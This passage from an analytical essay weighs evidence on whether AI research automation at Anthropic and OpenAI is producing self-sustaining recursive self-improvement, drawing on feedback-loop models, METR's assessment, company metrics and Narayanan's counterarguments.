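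At that strength, a breakthrough worth 1 ECI point would lead to a further 0.6 points, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. If each point instead made research 20% more productive, the product would be 1.3, and the gains would grow from 1 point to 1.3, 1.69 and 2.2, with the tenth above 10. Gains grow instead of shrinking when each point raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

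Even the weaker loop could more than double the speed of progress. If new staff and chips alone added 4 points a year, the feedback would eventually raise the pace to about 10. The faster progress would not be self-sustaining, and would slow again once companies stopped adding staff and chips.

The calibration is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Another estimate they list is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times. That would roughly double a and raise the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower a. Cunningham and colleagues also think b has been rising. Their model is a good guide to what companies should measure,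 but it can't establish which side of the threshold the companies are on.

A loop that passes the threshold could fall back below it. If software already runs at 50% of the chips' maximum speed, AI can at most make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. AI would rapidly improve the parts of training it is good at, and progress would then slow until AI could improve the rest.

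### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the index's ratings. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since AI may take over the routine jobs first.

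Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration were below a factor of two. Zvi Mowshowitz cites speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times from the technical reports on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, respectively. METR's November assessment raised the figure to 1.9, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

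METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI. By those estimates, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

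Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, someone who codes 12 times as fast still has to wait for chips, experiments and colleagues.

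Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds several times and have little confidence in this conclusion. The doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining, since a feedback loop well below that threshold could also cause it. It does make the question more urgent, because Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

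In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but disagreed with the company about how to classify the models. METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the heavy redactions in METR's assessment by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

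### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing about twice as many of its two-to-four-hour research tasks as in March, but their success still depended heavily on the type of work:

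| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

These figures come from OpenAI's November report, as described by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement since March.

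Use of agents has grown far faster than capabilities. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. New models take months to develop, so the recent surge in agents may not have had its full effect yet. But the 17% difference is far smaller than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

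Naam adds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts, though five months is a short period.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40% of the team is worthwhile only if agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are opinions, but respondents had to weigh a trade-off, so I trust them more than a poll in which people simply estimate how many times more productive agents make them.

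Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said that every central idea came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas but is not yet the main source of them, though they are only a few people's recollections, and researchers might understate a machine's help.

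### Whether agents can lead a research project

Company data mostly concern separate tasks, so they can't show whether an agent could take an open question and produce a convincing study. To test this, Narayanan's team chose problems on which researchers had written a paper but not yet made it public, and gave agents a budget of a few thousand dollars to work on each one. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the people judging their work had thought about the problem for months.

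*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two projects, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their August essay on the subject *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

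Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that satisfied the judges half the time would still fail both projects in a quarter of such tests. The judges may also have favoured work that resembled their own, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the failure fits OpenAI staff's claim that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

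Research taste is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about AI safety research. In a November newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that once a shortcut in the test is removed, newer models score worse than older ones, and some score below chance. Random guessing should score at about chance, so the below-chance scores suggest systematic disagreement with the people who wrote the answers. Mowshowitz suggests that this disagreement may reflect a different philosophy of research. The falling scores are therefore poor evidence that models' judgement is getting worse, but they also don't show it catching up with their coding ability.

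### Four separate dimensions

Many people in AI expect recursive self-improvement to lead almost automatically to AGI and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayanan calls this "a little bit silly", because he regards the following as four separate kinds of progress:

| Kind of progress | Narayanan's view |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Companies could achieve it in the lab, most likely by improving things they can measure, such as speed |
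| Humanlike AI | Still a long way off, partly because nobody has a clear test of creativity |
| Economically transformative AI | Existing models have the potential, but adapting to them will take decades |
| Superintelligence | Many of its supposed benefits depend on things outside the AI |

Cunningham and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so a company could make its AI systems rapidly better at optimising code while they improved only slowly at running a business or teaching a class. They call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad. They think acceleration in easily checked tasks alone is plausible, but say that progress on these tasks could eventually spill over into others.

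Narayanan is right that recursive self-improvement wouldn't guarantee humanlike AI. But his opponents need only claim that it would make humanlike AI much more likely. Models that improve on one benchmark usually improve on others, and thousands of automated researchers could also work directly on memory, creativity and other weaknesses. The four are logically separate, but that doesn't show they would arrive decades apart.

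### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan's argument about superintelligence relies on limits that more intelligence can't remove, such as those on clinical trials and weather forecasting. Predicting the weather precisely a year ahead is effectively impossible because weather is chaotic and tiny measurement errors keep growing. If these errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would allow only ten more doublings, or 20 more days of accurate forecasts.

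He thinks people are already close to the limit of possible performance at a surprising number of tasks, as they are at weather prediction. They are not close to it at chess or, judging by the experiments with elite debaters, at persuasion. Nobody has counted how many important tasks are of each kind, so this part of his case is largely conjecture.

These constraints limit what a superintelligence could do more than whether one could exist. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and they agree that it would not be omnipotent. A system that couldn't forecast next year's weather could still run a company or a cyberattack better than any human team. A new training method doesn't need a clinical trial, and although AI research has its own delays, companies can shorten some of them by buying more chips.

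### What each side has to assume

Scott Alexander considers recursive self-improvement one of the main points of disagreement, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely mentioned it. Genewein and colleagues describe the kind of growth that people on his side have in mind, which is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings would be over within 24 months.

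Genewein and colleagues don't expect anything to grow without limit. Shortages and other frictions usually slow growth and turn it into an S-shaped curve. But nobody knows where AI research would level off, and if that happened only after AI had far surpassed people, AI would still transform the world.

Alexander's case requires the loop to pass the threshold before shortages of chips, data or good judgement stop it, and to stay above the threshold until AI is far more capable than people. The gains also have to extend beyond easily checked tasks. A system that could only optimise code would be valuable, but it couldn't negotiate a treaty or run an army, both of which AI does in *AI 2027*.

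Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast still holds if any one of those conditions fails. If all of them are met, it depends entirely on barriers outside the technology. These barriers are also why they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. I find this reasoning unconvincing for systems much more capable than people, and they have accepted that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology. Recursive self-improvement therefore matters more to their view than they suggest.

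Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has proposed that AI developers track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement. The most useful number would be how much each new model speeds up a whole research project, because that is the least certain part of the loop.
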